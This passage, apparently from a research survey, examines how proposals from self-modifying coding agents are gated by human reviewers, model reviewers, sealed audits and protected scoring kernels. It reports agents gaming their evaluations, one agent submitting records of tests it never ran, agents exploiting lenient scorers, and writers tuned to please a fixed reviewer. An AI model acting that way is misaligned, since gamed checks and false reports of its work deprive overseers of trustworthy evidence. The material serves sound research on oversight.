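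Reviewers also react to who submitted a change. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes mattered most to whether a change was merged, for both people and agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's, but nearly all the approved ones in both groups were merged. In one project, a deletion stalled when a bot account submitted it, but the same deletion was merged under a human author.

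These reviewers were often stricter with agents, so the evidence does not show that people approve AI-written code with little scrutiny. It does suggest that some approvals depend on the submitter's reputation as well as on the code. A self-changing agent submits every proposal under the same name, so a long record of harmless changes could lead reviewers to check a dangerous one less carefully.

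### Whether a person must approve every self-change

One argument for mandatory approval is accountability. If an accepted change deletes customers' files, somebody should have had the authority to stop it and should be able to explain why they didn't. An agent can record its reasons, but it can't bear responsibility for the damage. Another argument is that somebody outside the system should judge a change's purpose. An agent that has started to pursue the wrong goal may write changes, tests and explanations that all serve that goal.

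Woodruff adds that slow review can be a sign that the safeguard works. He argues that code grew faster than finished work because reviewers caught problems and sent changes back. That is plausible, since reviewers did ask for more changes, but some of the extra code may have been of little use.

The main argument against requiring human approval is that a reviewer can approve a change without reading it. If a reviewer approves everything, their approval is no evidence that a change is good, but it still puts their name on the change. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the result, in which a person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

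The startup in *Who Approved This?* required each pull request to be approved from an account other than its author's. Of the 360 approvals that counted, 88 came from the lead's account on the engineers' pull requests, and agent sessions submitted all 88. One engineer described his practice as "I answer agent work with agent review, but I re-validate the findings". The platform records such a check, a full reading and a conditional approval in the same way. The rule may still have had some effect, since reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests under it, compared with 2.7% before.

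Mandatory approval also limits how much an organisation gains from faster coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to replace the other. In a standard formula with this elasticity and equal weights, output $Y$ depends on AI effort $A$ and human effort $H$ as

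$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If both start at 1, doubling AI effort $A$ raises output by 21%, and increasing it without limit raises output by only 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the result shows why firms will want to relax review. Chen and Stratton's model predicts that software output will grow by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff worries that firms will speed up approvals by lowering the standard, since a chart of approval times would look the same whether or not they had.

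Mandatory approval is most useful when the agent proposes changes no faster than people can read them. If it proposes them faster, an organisation has to let some through without a human reading them or accept that many of its approvals mean very little. Limiting the number of open proposals would protect reviewers' time but would delay good changes.

### How much of the code somebody has to understand

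Even a reviewer with plenty of time may not understand the code well enough to judge a change. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur argued that programmers' knowledge of why a program is built the way it is cannot be fully written down. He described a team that set out to extend another group's compiler. The team had the full source code and documentation, but several of its proposed changes would have damaged the compiler's structure. The group that wrote the compiler saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives that used what was already there.

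No individual has a complete mental model of a large system's code, although on this view somebody should keep one, and people who stop writing the code will gradually lose theirs. The company that He and colleagues studied had about 6.5 million lines of code in more than 1,000 repositories. Reading all of it once at 400 lines an hour would take about eight working years, and by then much of it would have changed.

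Large organisations rely on different people knowing different parts of the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, reviewers already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff concludes that the number of people who understand each part limits review capacity, so hiring more reviewers helps only after they have learned the code. How much understanding a reviewer needs depends on what could go wrong. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team that maintains a ten-year-old application.

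An agent's harness is much smaller than that company's codebase, so one person might be able to know all of it. But it is hard to keep that knowledge current while the agent rewrites the code. Each change that nobody reads leaves the reviewers less prepared for the next one. They can ask the agent to explain the code, but then they rely on the agent's own explanations to judge its proposals.

Tests can also reduce how much a reviewer has to remember. If a test checks that the trimming routine keeps the first message of a long conversation, later reviewers can block a change that drops the message without knowing what it contains, as long as the agent cannot remove the test.

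## Language models as reviewers

A language model can read every proposed change in full, however many arrive. He and colleagues studied a company whose reviewers could no longer do this. A model can also read far more of the surrounding code than a person would for a routine change. The value of its approval depends on how often it misses faults, and few published figures measure that.

### How a verification agent reaches a verdict

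In the simplest form of model review, a model receives the diff and answers accept or reject. For the faster trimming routine, the diff leaves out the code that puts the user's instructions in the first message, so the model has the same difficulty as a person reading only the diff. A verification agent is a model that can also search the repository and run programs. It could handle the change as follows:

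1. It reads the diff and the code around the routine, and finds that another part of the harness stores the user's instructions in the first message.
2. It forms a suspicion precise enough to test, namely that the new routine drops the first message when a conversation exceeds the limit.
3. It runs both versions on a conversation that exceeds the limit, and only the new version drops the first message.
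4. A second agent tries to refute the finding, for example by looking for code that puts the instructions back. If there are several such agents, they can vote, and the system keeps the finding only if most of them uphold it.
5. The system ranks the remaining findings by severity and blocks the change if any of them is serious enough.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a commercial service in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, check their findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest. The service only posts comments, and a person still approves the change. According to Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a team can use its own software to block merges based on the number of findings at each severity.

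Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, report how many findings remained after each step of a similar process. They used it to audit 82 programs that grade a benchmark's tasks, rather than to review proposed changes. One agent reported 723 suspected faults. A second agent rejected any fault it doubted, which left 158. The researchers then ran test cases for 70 of these, which confirmed 36 and disproved two. Nearly all the others were inconclusive because the benchmark's own reference solution did not get full marks on the researchers' machines.

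The surviving findings were almost always right when running the code gave a clear answer. But the second agent may have discarded real faults. It rejected most findings on the grounds that the behaviour was intended or the severity overstated, which are matters of judgement. The researchers ran test cases only for findings that survived.

### False alarms and missed faults

Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that are right, and recall is the share of real faults that it finds. A reviewer that reports every suspicion has high recall and low precision.

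Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained for its coding agent, Codex. They gave up some recall for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that is often wrong. They want findings for which this quantity is as large as possible:

$$pS - V - (1-p)F.$$

A finding is worth reporting if the result is positive, which means that

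$$p > \frac{V + F}{S + F}.$$

Suppose checking a finding takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A bug that would waste two hours later is worth reporting if the reviewer is at least 15% sure of it. A style problem that would waste 15 minutes is worth reporting only if the reviewer is more than 80% sure.

When an agent changes itself and a program handles the review findings, a false alarm leads to another round of revision, while a missed fault enters the version that writes the next proposals. A reviewer in this role should therefore act on suspicions that a commercial reviewer would not report, unless doing so would block most good changes. Trębacz and colleagues similarly accept more false alarms from the automatic checks they use while training a model, because those checks have to catch as many mistakes as possible.

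Better access to the code can improve both precision and recall. When GPT-5 saw only the diff, it found many important faults but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the repository and run code, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms.

Pairing a model with a person can also help. According to The Decoder's *CriticGPT*, people who used the 2024 OpenAI model of that name wrote more thorough criticism than people working alone and reported fewer invented errors than the model alone. The experiment covered only fairly short pieces of code.

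### What the companies' figures measure

Anthropic runs its code review service on nearly all its own pull requests. The share receiving substantive review comments has since risen from 16% to 54%. Engineers mark less than 1% of the service's findings as incorrect. The service reports findings on 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and on 31% of those under 50 lines. In one case, it found that a routine-looking one-line change would have broken a service's authentication.

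A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs \$15 to \$25. At that price, reviewing the 44.3 monthly pull requests per developer that He and colleagues counted would cost about \$660 to \$1,110.

The share of findings marked incorrect does not measure missed faults, because a missed fault produces no finding to mark. Suppose 100 changes contain one serious fault each, and the service correctly reports 20 of the faults and nothing else. None of its findings would be incorrect, but it would have missed 80 faults. The share may also understate how often findings are wrong, since an engineer can ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

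At OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This measure is more demanding because somebody has to act on the comment, but it also leaves out faults the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues did test recall, using faults that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of these even when it used far fewer tokens than the model that wrote the code. This test cannot include faults that the earlier reviewer missed. Measuring those requires another source of known faults, such as failing tests or deliberately planted mistakes.

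### Verifier strength

Wang and Qi propose a single number for how far a gate's verdicts can be trusted. Verifier strength, $\sigma$, is the Matthews correlation between the gate's verdicts and those of a trusted reference on the same cases. If $TP$ is the number of good cases the gate accepts, $TN$ the bad ones it rejects, $FP$ the bad ones it accepts and $FN$ the good ones it rejects, then

$$\sigma = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

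The result is 1 if the two always agree and −1 if they always disagree. If a gate always gives the same answer, the fraction is 0/0, which by convention counts as 0.

The model judge from the first section, for example, assessed 80 records of an airline agent's work. Its assessments were compared mainly with those of a program that checked the final state of the airline's database.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
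|---|---|---|
| Reference passes | 30 | 8 |
| Reference fails | 4 | 38 |

$$\sigma = \frac{30 \cdot 38 - 4 \cdot 8}{\sqrt{34 \cdot 38 \cdot 42 \cdot 46}} \approx 0.70$$

The judge's accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the reference, is 85%. Accuracy is misleading when most cases have the same correct verdict. If 95 of 100 proposed changes are good, a gate that approves everything is 95% accurate, but its strength is 0 because it approves good and bad changes alike.

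Two gates of similar strength can differ in which kind of error they make more often. The judge accepted 10% of the failures and rejected 21% of the successes. Another automatic check, which compared the agent's actions with a reference list, had a strength of 0.67 but accepted 21% of the failures and rejected 12% of the successes. By the formula in the first section, the judge's approval multiplies the odds that a case is good by about 8, and the other check's approval by about 4. The test covered only 20 different tasks, so this difference could be due to chance. Wang and Qi recommend a separate limit on false acceptances where these would do serious harm.

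Strength also depends on the share of cases that are good. If only one in ten were good and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge's strength would fall from 0.70 to 0.56.

All four false acceptances came from repeated attempts at one task, and the eight false rejections came from only two tasks, so the judge's true strength could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.00. Wang and Qi calculate that showing a judge accepts at most 5% of failures would require it to reject all the failures from about 59 separate tasks, which matches the 3/n limit for tests.

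Their platform lets a change take effect without human sign-off only if somebody has measured the verifier's strength and the platform has kept the old version. They could not confirm that weaker verifiers choose worse changes. When they made a verifier uninformative by randomly flipping its verdicts, the changes it chose scored 6.7 percentage points lower than those chosen with the correct verdicts. But the uncertainty range included no effect, and they estimate that a clear answer would take about 220 test tasks.

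### A judge that ignored part of its instructions

A second judge on the same platform rated the diversity of training data from 0 to 1. The data were records of an agent's work, collected before the platform retrained a model, and the platform did not use them if the score was too low. The judge was instructed to reward data from many different starting tasks and to penalise imbalance, where a few tasks supply most of the examples. Its prompt included the imbalance as a number.

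With three starting tasks, the judge returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied 33% of the examples or 83%. Wang and Qi tested 37 configurations, which differed in model, prompt, data and other factors. In nine of them, the score was the same at all four levels of imbalance. All nine used the smallest of the three models tested, which was the one in production. But 33 of the 37 configurations used that model, so this count alone is not evidence that the model was the cause. When all three models received identical inputs, only the smallest model's score did not change with the imbalance.

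The failure was hard to predict. With data from another agent, the production judge responded to imbalance when there were three starting tasks but not when there were four, five or eight. It never reported an error. Wang and Qi describe two cheap checks that expose such failures:

- Remove every mention of the property that the judge is supposed to assess, and compare the scores. If they stay the same, the judge is ignoring that property. This took 40 calls to the model.
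- For each technical setting the judge relies on, send an input that would get a different answer if the setting had no effect. One of the three settings that failed was a fixed output format. The company's own gateway passed on the requests without it and gave no warning.

A similar check for a code reviewer is to submit the trimming routine both with and without the code that keeps the first message. If the reviewer gives both versions the same verdict, it is missing the fault.

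The diversity judge improved when its instructions told it to give a score of at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples. It followed this rule in all 30 runs, while the original wording never produced a score that low on the same inputs. Wang and Qi propose repeating the checks whenever the model, prompt or request format changes, and treating any earlier measurement of strength as out of date.

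Model judges can also be inconsistent. When Zhang and colleagues ran the MCP-Atlas benchmark's judge twice on the same answers, it changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks.

### Checks that a model writes in advance

A model can also write a checking program before any attempt at a task exists. Veritas, a system by Zhang and colleagues, gives a coding agent a task description and the starting environment but no correct solution, and the agent writes a program that returns pass or fail. The researchers excluded tasks whose official tests seemed unreliable, then compared the programs' verdicts with the official ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like verifier strength, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a constant answer. They counted a missing verdict as an error.

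The same model was run in eight harnesses. On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that also supplied Wang and Qi's airline records, agreement ranged from 0.16 to 0.79 and was highest with the Veritas harness. A checker's strength therefore depends heavily on the software around the model.

Veritas gives the agent a description of the evidence the checking program will receive, rules of the field that the task leaves unstated, and principles for writing checks. In one task, a bank's agent had to verify a customer's identity. An ordinary coding agent wrote a checker that accepted a conversation containing a date of birth, even though the database held no record of the verification. Under Veritas's instructions, checks must be based on the database wherever possible, because the agent being checked can easily claim in conversation to have done something it has not.

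The resulting checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they rejected 97% of untouched environments and 89% of those with incomplete or damaged results, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. An approval step with these error rates would block more than half of the good changes. Zhang and colleagues constructed most of the attempts they tested, and real ones may be harder to judge. They have not yet used the checkers to select an agent's changes to itself.

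### Reviewers that evolve with the agents they judge

If the proposer improves and the reviewer stays the same, the proposer may learn what that reviewer accepts. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports this for an agent that writes scientific papers. With a fixed model reviewer, the search ended with a writer whose papers the reviewer accepted in all 75 validation cases. The same reviewer judged only about 78% of human-written papers correctly. A model reviewer can thus become less reliable with repeated use, as a test set does.

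Their system lets the reviewer change too. It keeps an archive of versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and each version contains a task agent, a reviewer and the code that edits both. One reviewer judges all the agents' work for a fixed period. The system then compares reviewers on a fixed set of examples with known answers, and replaces the current reviewer only if another scores higher. After a replacement, it erases all scores that depended on the old reviewer.

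In one experiment, the agents solved programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. For each task, the anchor contained one patch that had passed the official tests and one that had failed. The failing patches still passed 91% of the tests on average. Iacob and colleagues also compared the reviewers' verdicts with the test results for patches that the agents produced during the search.

| Reviewer | Anchor score | Passing patches accepted | Failing patches accepted |
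|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier reviewers | 0.19–0.36 | 89–100% | 82–100% |
| Last reviewer | 0.48 | 35.0% | 20.8% |

The anchor score is a cautious estimate that gives less credit when there is little evidence. A reviewer can beat its predecessor on the anchor and still be almost useless for deciding which patches to approve. One reviewer with a score of 0.36 accepted exactly 92% of both the passing and the failing patches, so its approval gave no information about whether a patch was a passing one. However, it had judged only 25 failing patches.

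The last reviewer was stricter with both failing and passing patches. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with 85% for its predecessors, and 47% of the passing ones, compared with 89%. It judged 1,181 patches in all, of which 298 had failed the tests. Its verdicts were right for 46% of the patches, while approving every patch would have been right for 75%. By the formula above, its strength was still higher, at about 0.13, compared with 0 for approving every patch.

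The search changed how the reviewers worked. The first reviewers read the patch once and gave a verdict. A later one wrote a checklist from the task description before reading the patch, and the last one applied the patch to a copy of the repository.

The best agent from this search solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the best from a comparable search without evolving reviewers solved 21 (75.0%). The system found this agent while the reviewers were still accepting nearly everything, so their verdicts probably contributed little. Another possible explanation for the difference is that work on the reviewer also improved the agent, since 83% of the accepted code changes edited both roles or affected code they shared.

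### Errors that writer and reviewer share

When one model writes a change and the same model reviews it, the reviewer may miss the faults that the writer failed to notice. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share $m$ of the bad changes, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

If two language models review the same changes and each misses 30% of the flawed ones, 9% of the flawed changes get past both when their errors are independent, 19.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 30% when they always miss the same ones. A second reviewer, or a vote among several, therefore helps much less if their errors overlap.

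OpenAI has some evidence on whether a model misses more faults in its own code, because its code writer, Codex, and its code reviewer use the same underlying model. Pull request authors acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments when Codex had written all the code, and on 53% when people had written it. The reviewer also found a larger share of the known faults in human-written code, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code when it had less time to reason. Shared blind spots or subtler faults in Codex's code could explain these differences. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer about equally effective on both kinds of code.

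In the DeepSWE experiment, GPT-6 Astra both wrote and reviewed the patches during the search, while other models had written the patches in the anchor. This may be why a better anchor score did not always mean better verdicts during the search, but the two sets of patches also differed in other ways.

A model may also favour its own output. In the experiment with scientific papers, the most accurate reviewer accepted 45% of the papers by people and 64% to 86% of those by two of the evolved writers, which used the same model as the reviewer. Iacob and colleagues attribute this to self-preference. However, both searches had selected writers by how well their papers did with model reviewers, and no person judged whether the papers were good.

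The researchers reduced the gap by rewarding later reviewers for rejecting generated papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers. It accepted 29% and 31% of the papers by the two writers from the search with evolving reviewers, but 10% of those by the third writer. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the most accurate reviewer. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if equal shares of the papers deserve acceptance, and nobody established that they do.

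Using a model from another company does not guarantee independent errors. One Terminal-Bench task requires finding certain positions in protein sequences, but the supplied data do not fully determine them. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each running in its own company's harness, write separate checkers for the task. Both checkers required an exact match to a guessed answer, so both rejected the correct solution.

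A direct test would collect faulty changes written by models from several families, have models from those same families review all of them, and compare which faults each reviewer misses. None of these studies ran that comparison. An organisation could run it on its own past changes if it knows which ones were faulty.

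## Keeping the gate outside the system's control

A reviewer that uses the same model as the writer may miss the same faults. A proposer can also influence a gate more directly, by writing its tests, reading them, editing them, or adjusting each proposal to the last verdict. A gate is independent if the proposer can raise its approval rate only by making better changes. Four questions help to judge how close a gate comes to this:

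- Who writes the evidence? Tests written by the proposer can contain its own mistakes.
- Who can read the evidence? A proposer that knows the test inputs can write code that handles only those.
- Who can change the evidence? This includes the scoring program and the acceptance threshold as well as the tests.
- How much feedback does the proposer receive? Exact scores reveal more about hidden tests than a plain accept or reject.

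Only one of the four questions matters for a proof gate, where the proposer must be unable to change the specification or the checker. All four matter for a test gate because it covers only a sample of inputs. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that protection has to cover the test data, the grading rules and access to the results.

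### Shared mistakes and deliberate gaming

Agents sometimes defeat the measurement used to evaluate them, as one variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine did. An agent's own tests can also miss errors without any such tampering, because the same mistake can shape both the code and the test. Suppose an agent assumes that the trimming routine is meant to keep the newest messages. It writes code that does this and a test that checks for it. The code passes the test but still drops the user's instructions.

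When a model sees the code before it writes the tests, the tests often miss the code's faults. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests written after faulty code detected only 14% of faults, significantly less than tests written independently. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that models can mistake faulty behaviour for intended behaviour and write tests that require it. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, calls the correctness of test oracles a central challenge for the same reason.

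Repeating the agent's claim doesn't add evidence for it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes reports that agreed with each other but all came from one failed attempt. It recommends inspecting the repository or the live configuration instead of asking the agent whether the work is done.

Locking and hiding the tests makes gaming harder, but a faulty routine still passes if its test contains the agent's misunderstanding. Correcting such a shared mistake requires evidence from another source. *Nidus* (2026) describes an agent that submitted records of passed checks for features it had never tested. The system's server now computes a digital fingerprint of the test files itself, so an agent cannot submit a record without running the tests, though the tests may still check the wrong thing.

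### Agents that rewrite both a program and its tests

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) measured how far an agent's own tests can drift from its real performance. Each run started with a weak program for playing an Atari game and a first set of tests. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the program, the tests and their results, then rewrote the program and the tests. Without protection, the new version always replaced the old one. The study then measured the final program's real score in hidden games, six for each of five random seeds.

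Seven models each wrote programs to play five games. All 35 combinations ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but in 15 of them the program played worse than random. In Pong, six of the seven models produced programs that scored −21, the worst possible result, but at least 0.83 on their own tests. In Breakout, GPT-5.5's programs scored 1.00 on their own tests but averaged 7.4 in the game over three runs, compared with 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human reference.

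Some agents never found a good strategy, and others found one but then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while nearly all its own tests kept passing.

The hidden games also behaved differently from the ones the agents could see, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action, so part of the gap comes from conditions the agents could not have learned about. An agent's tests can miss the conditions of real use for the same reason.

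### The sealed audit

Guo and colleagues' remedy is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. The agent keeps its tests for debugging, but they no longer decide whether a change takes effect. A fixed program runs the incumbent and the candidate in hidden games, separate from those used for the final measurement. If $b$ is the incumbent's average score and $c$ the candidate's, the gate accepts when

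$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min}, \rho|b|).$$

Here $\delta_{\min}$ is a minimum permitted loss and $\rho$ is a permitted loss as a fraction of the incumbent's score. If $\rho$ is 10%, the incumbent scores 20 and $\delta_{\min}$ is no more than 2, a candidate needs at least 18. The allowance stops random variation from blocking harmless changes. But the comparison is always with the latest version, so small losses can add up over many rounds.

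The audit has four conditions:

- The system fixes the audit games, so the agent cannot choose easy ones.
- The agent never sees the games, their settings or the scores, so it cannot adapt to them.
- The agent receives only accept or reject, so the audit score does not become its new target.
- After a rejection, the system keeps the old program and the old tests, so the damage does not reach the next round.

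To find out which of these matter, the researchers compared the audit with weaker arrangements on Breakout. The table gives the average real scores of three of the six models:

| Arrangement | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7.4 | 7.9 | 19.1 |
| The agent may only make its tests stricter | 7.2 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| The program must beat a trivial one | 5.4 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
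| The agent's own tests act as the gate | 7.2 | 13.4 | 7.6 |
| Sealed audit | 15.2 | 30.0 | 35.1 |
| Same audit, but the agent sees the scores | 8.3 | 28.0 | 12.7 |

The second and third arrangements each did worse than no protection for four of the six models. An agent can write strict tests for unrepresentative situations, and an agent that has lost a much better strategy can still easily beat a trivial program. The sealed audit did better than no protection for all six models.

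When the agent could see the audit's scores, the average fell for five models and stayed the same for the sixth. The size of this effect is uncertain, because there were only three runs per arrangement and Doubao's results with the sealed audit varied by 52 points.

This comparison gave the arrangements different numbers of proposals. A smaller experiment with four models gave each arrangement the same number, and the average real score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with the agent's own tests as the gate, and 15.4 with the sealed audit. About four fifths of the improvement came from a gate that used only the agent's tests but kept the old version after a rejection. Guo and colleagues conclude that some external signal is necessary when an agent writes its own tests, but in this experiment being able to keep the old version mattered more than that signal.

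The audit can also be wrong. In one run, it accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, which prevented further losses but left the real score at 13.8. In three other games, the audit raised the final score in nine of twelve comparisons and left two unchanged.

### A limit on what a gate can learn from its evidence

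Guo and colleagues also prove a limit for gates that rely on evidence the agent can see. Let $P_+$ be the probability distribution of this evidence for good changes (here, those that make nothing worse), and $P_-$ the distribution for bad ones. The total variation distance between them, $\mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if good and bad changes produce the same evidence equally often, and 1 if the evidence always distinguishes them.

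A gate accepts when the evidence falls in some set $S$. Its false rejection rate is $r = 1 - P_+(S)$ and its false acceptance rate is $a = P_-(S)$. Adding the two gives

$$r + a = 1 - \big(P_+(S) - P_-(S)\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-),$$

because the difference in brackets cannot exceed the total variation distance.

Suppose the only evidence is whether a change passes the agent's own tests, and that 98% of good changes and 90% of bad ones pass. The distance is 0.08, so the two error rates must add up to at least 92%. A gate that accepts every passing change rejects 2% of the good ones and accepts 90% of the bad ones. A stricter rule can accept fewer bad changes only by rejecting more good ones, and under any rule at least one error rate is 46% or more. By the formula in the first section, approval multiplies the odds that a change is good by only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09.

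If an audit rejects 5% of good changes and accepts 30% of bad ones, a gate that uses only the audit lowers the total of these two error rates to 35%. Combining the audit with the agent's tests might lower it further.

The derivation does not depend on who wrote the evidence, so the bound does not show that self-written tests are useless or that an outside audit will help. If the agent tests whether the first message survives, its tests can separate good trimming routines from bad ones very well. An outside audit that contains only short conversations would not detect the faulty routine. The bound also does not give the size of the distance for a real agent. Somebody has to measure that with changes already known to be good or bad.

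### Giving the proposer enough feedback to improve

An agent that learns only whether each change passed has little information to guide the next one. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using separate tasks for learning and for approval. Its optimizer agent edits another agent's harness and can also rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes, but it cannot change how the system evaluates and selects harnesses.

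The optimizer can run drafts on 110 training tasks and inspect everything that happens. The system uses 50 other tasks, the validation set, to choose which version to keep. The optimizer has no access to these tasks, but after each round it receives its accuracy, the identifiers of tasks that its latest edit fixed or broke, and the number of errors in its code. This feedback is far more than one bit, so Wang and colleagues warn that validation accuracy can overstate real performance. They report final results on a further 108 tasks.

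Running drafts before submitting them was important. An optimizer that could rewrite itself but not run drafts never produced a version that beat the original on the validation tasks. When it could do both, the selected version solved 41.1% of the test tasks, compared with 34.0% for the original. An optimizer that could run drafts but not rewrite itself reached 39.8%. Each arrangement was tested only once, so the small difference between 41.1% and 39.8% could be due to chance.

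They also prove that reading old records more carefully has limited value. Suppose a failure has two possible causes with probabilities $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and each needs a different repair. Let $\beta_0$ measure how similar the records look under the two causes, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). Without new evidence, the chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\beta_0^2.$$

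If the causes are equally likely and $\beta_0 = 0.8$, this is 16%. A new check can lower it only if the check's result depends on the cause.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also recommends against using the same model judge to guide the changes and to produce the final results, because the agent will probably adapt to that judge's biases and the reported results will not show it.

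### Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with an explicit boundary between editable and protected parts. The editable part, called the genome, contains prompts, tools, stored skills, notes and the procedure for proposing changes. The protected part, called the kernel, contains the scoring programs, hidden test data, version history, budget and gate. Agents run in containers that never include the kernel's files.

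A proposed change to the genome goes through these steps:

1. The kernel compares the protected files byte by byte with the originals and rejects the change if any of them differs. It also rejects changes to more than 12 files.
2. It grades the new version on two sets of tasks, one of which is held out. Neither score may fall by more than 0.03.
3. It rejects the change if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run.
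4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the change waits for a person, because such a large gain may mean that something is wrong with the test.

This gate has fully evaluated only one change that the system wrote for itself, a set of four short lessons from earlier work. The score on the first set of tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the held-out score stayed at 1.000, but the cost doubled, so the gate rejected the change. All the system's reported discoveries came from its original genome. The design shows how to protect a gate, but there is almost no evidence yet on how well this gate selects improvements.

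There is more evidence on the scoring programs, which also judge the system's solutions to research problems. Ganesan, who operated the system, wrote these programs for most of the problems. The agents could not edit them, but two were exploitable for a full iteration before he fixed them. One scoring formula gave so much partial credit for near misses that an unconfirmed result outscored a confirmed one. Agents exploited lenient scoring four times in all, and twice they wrote this in their own reports or notes before he noticed it in the scores.

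Protecting a scoring program from edits doesn't correct its mistakes, so Ganesan also tested some of the programs on cases with known answers. The final version of one, which judges possible planets in telescope data, accepted 47 of 60 known candidates in one group and 30 of 49 known planets in another. It rejected all 80 fake claims, so by the 3/n limit its false acceptance rate for such claims is below about 4%. Real mistakes may be harder to recognise than random fakes. Pu and colleagues add that contaminated benchmarks can introduce faults into a self-modifying agent, and that its successors can inherit them.

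### A loop that requires evidence at each step

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar separation to the stages of ordinary coding work. When an agent says that a change is tested, reviewed or done, the paper's loop treats this as a claim and moves to the next stage only if the evidence is recent, belongs to the current version of the source code, and can be verified by a program. The paper uses "proof" to mean this kind of evidence, not a mathematical proof.

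*LoopSkill* (2026), a later system with similar aims, gives an example of why the version matters. A reviewer's comment on a patch with the same filename as the one awaiting approval does not prove that the reviewer saw the same patch.

Huang and colleagues compared several loops, with 1,800 runs of each in which they had planted a problem. They counted the runs in which the final code passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones:

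| Loop | Hidden failures in 1,800 runs |
|---|---|
| No gate | 31 (1.7%) |
| A reviewer gives advice, but cannot block the change | 14 (0.8%) |
| The review has to pass before work continues | 2 (0.1%) |

The last two loops used nearly the same amount of computing, which suggests that the power to block a change matters as well as the review itself. But the experiment used one model family and only 24 different tasks. A count of hidden failures also doesn't measure how often a loop finishes its work.

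The Proof-or-Stop project page also reports that, in one set of findings, 93% came from independent review while the author's own tests were passing. This supports using a second source of evidence. However, the percentage does not measure what share of all faults the tests missed, because authors usually fix what their tests reveal before asking for review.

### Changing a gate that the system cannot change

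Because a protected gate does not improve with the agent, it can become less useful as the agent gets better. In one of Ganesan's experiments, agents redesigned part of a computer chip to use less energy. The score reached its maximum when energy use fell by half. Both agents in the first round achieved that, so later designs could not score higher, and one agent resubmitted an existing design unchanged. Ganesan moved the maximum to a much lower energy level, and the next session cut energy use by 78% from the original. A gate's hidden tests also become weaker evidence with repeated use, so the error budgets described earlier require fresh ones.

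The agent's usual gate cannot safely approve its own replacement. An agent can raise its score by adopting a more lenient test, and a proof system cannot in general prove that its own rules are sound. Changes to the gate therefore need a separate approval step that relies on something the agent does not control.

Pu and colleagues suggest freezing a set of past candidates, judging them with both the old and the new gate, and comparing the verdicts with a protected reference. If the two gates disagree on, say, 12 of 200 candidates, checking those 12 against the reference is enough to show which gate is more accurate on this set. Some of the other 188 should also be checked, since both gates may have made the same mistakes.

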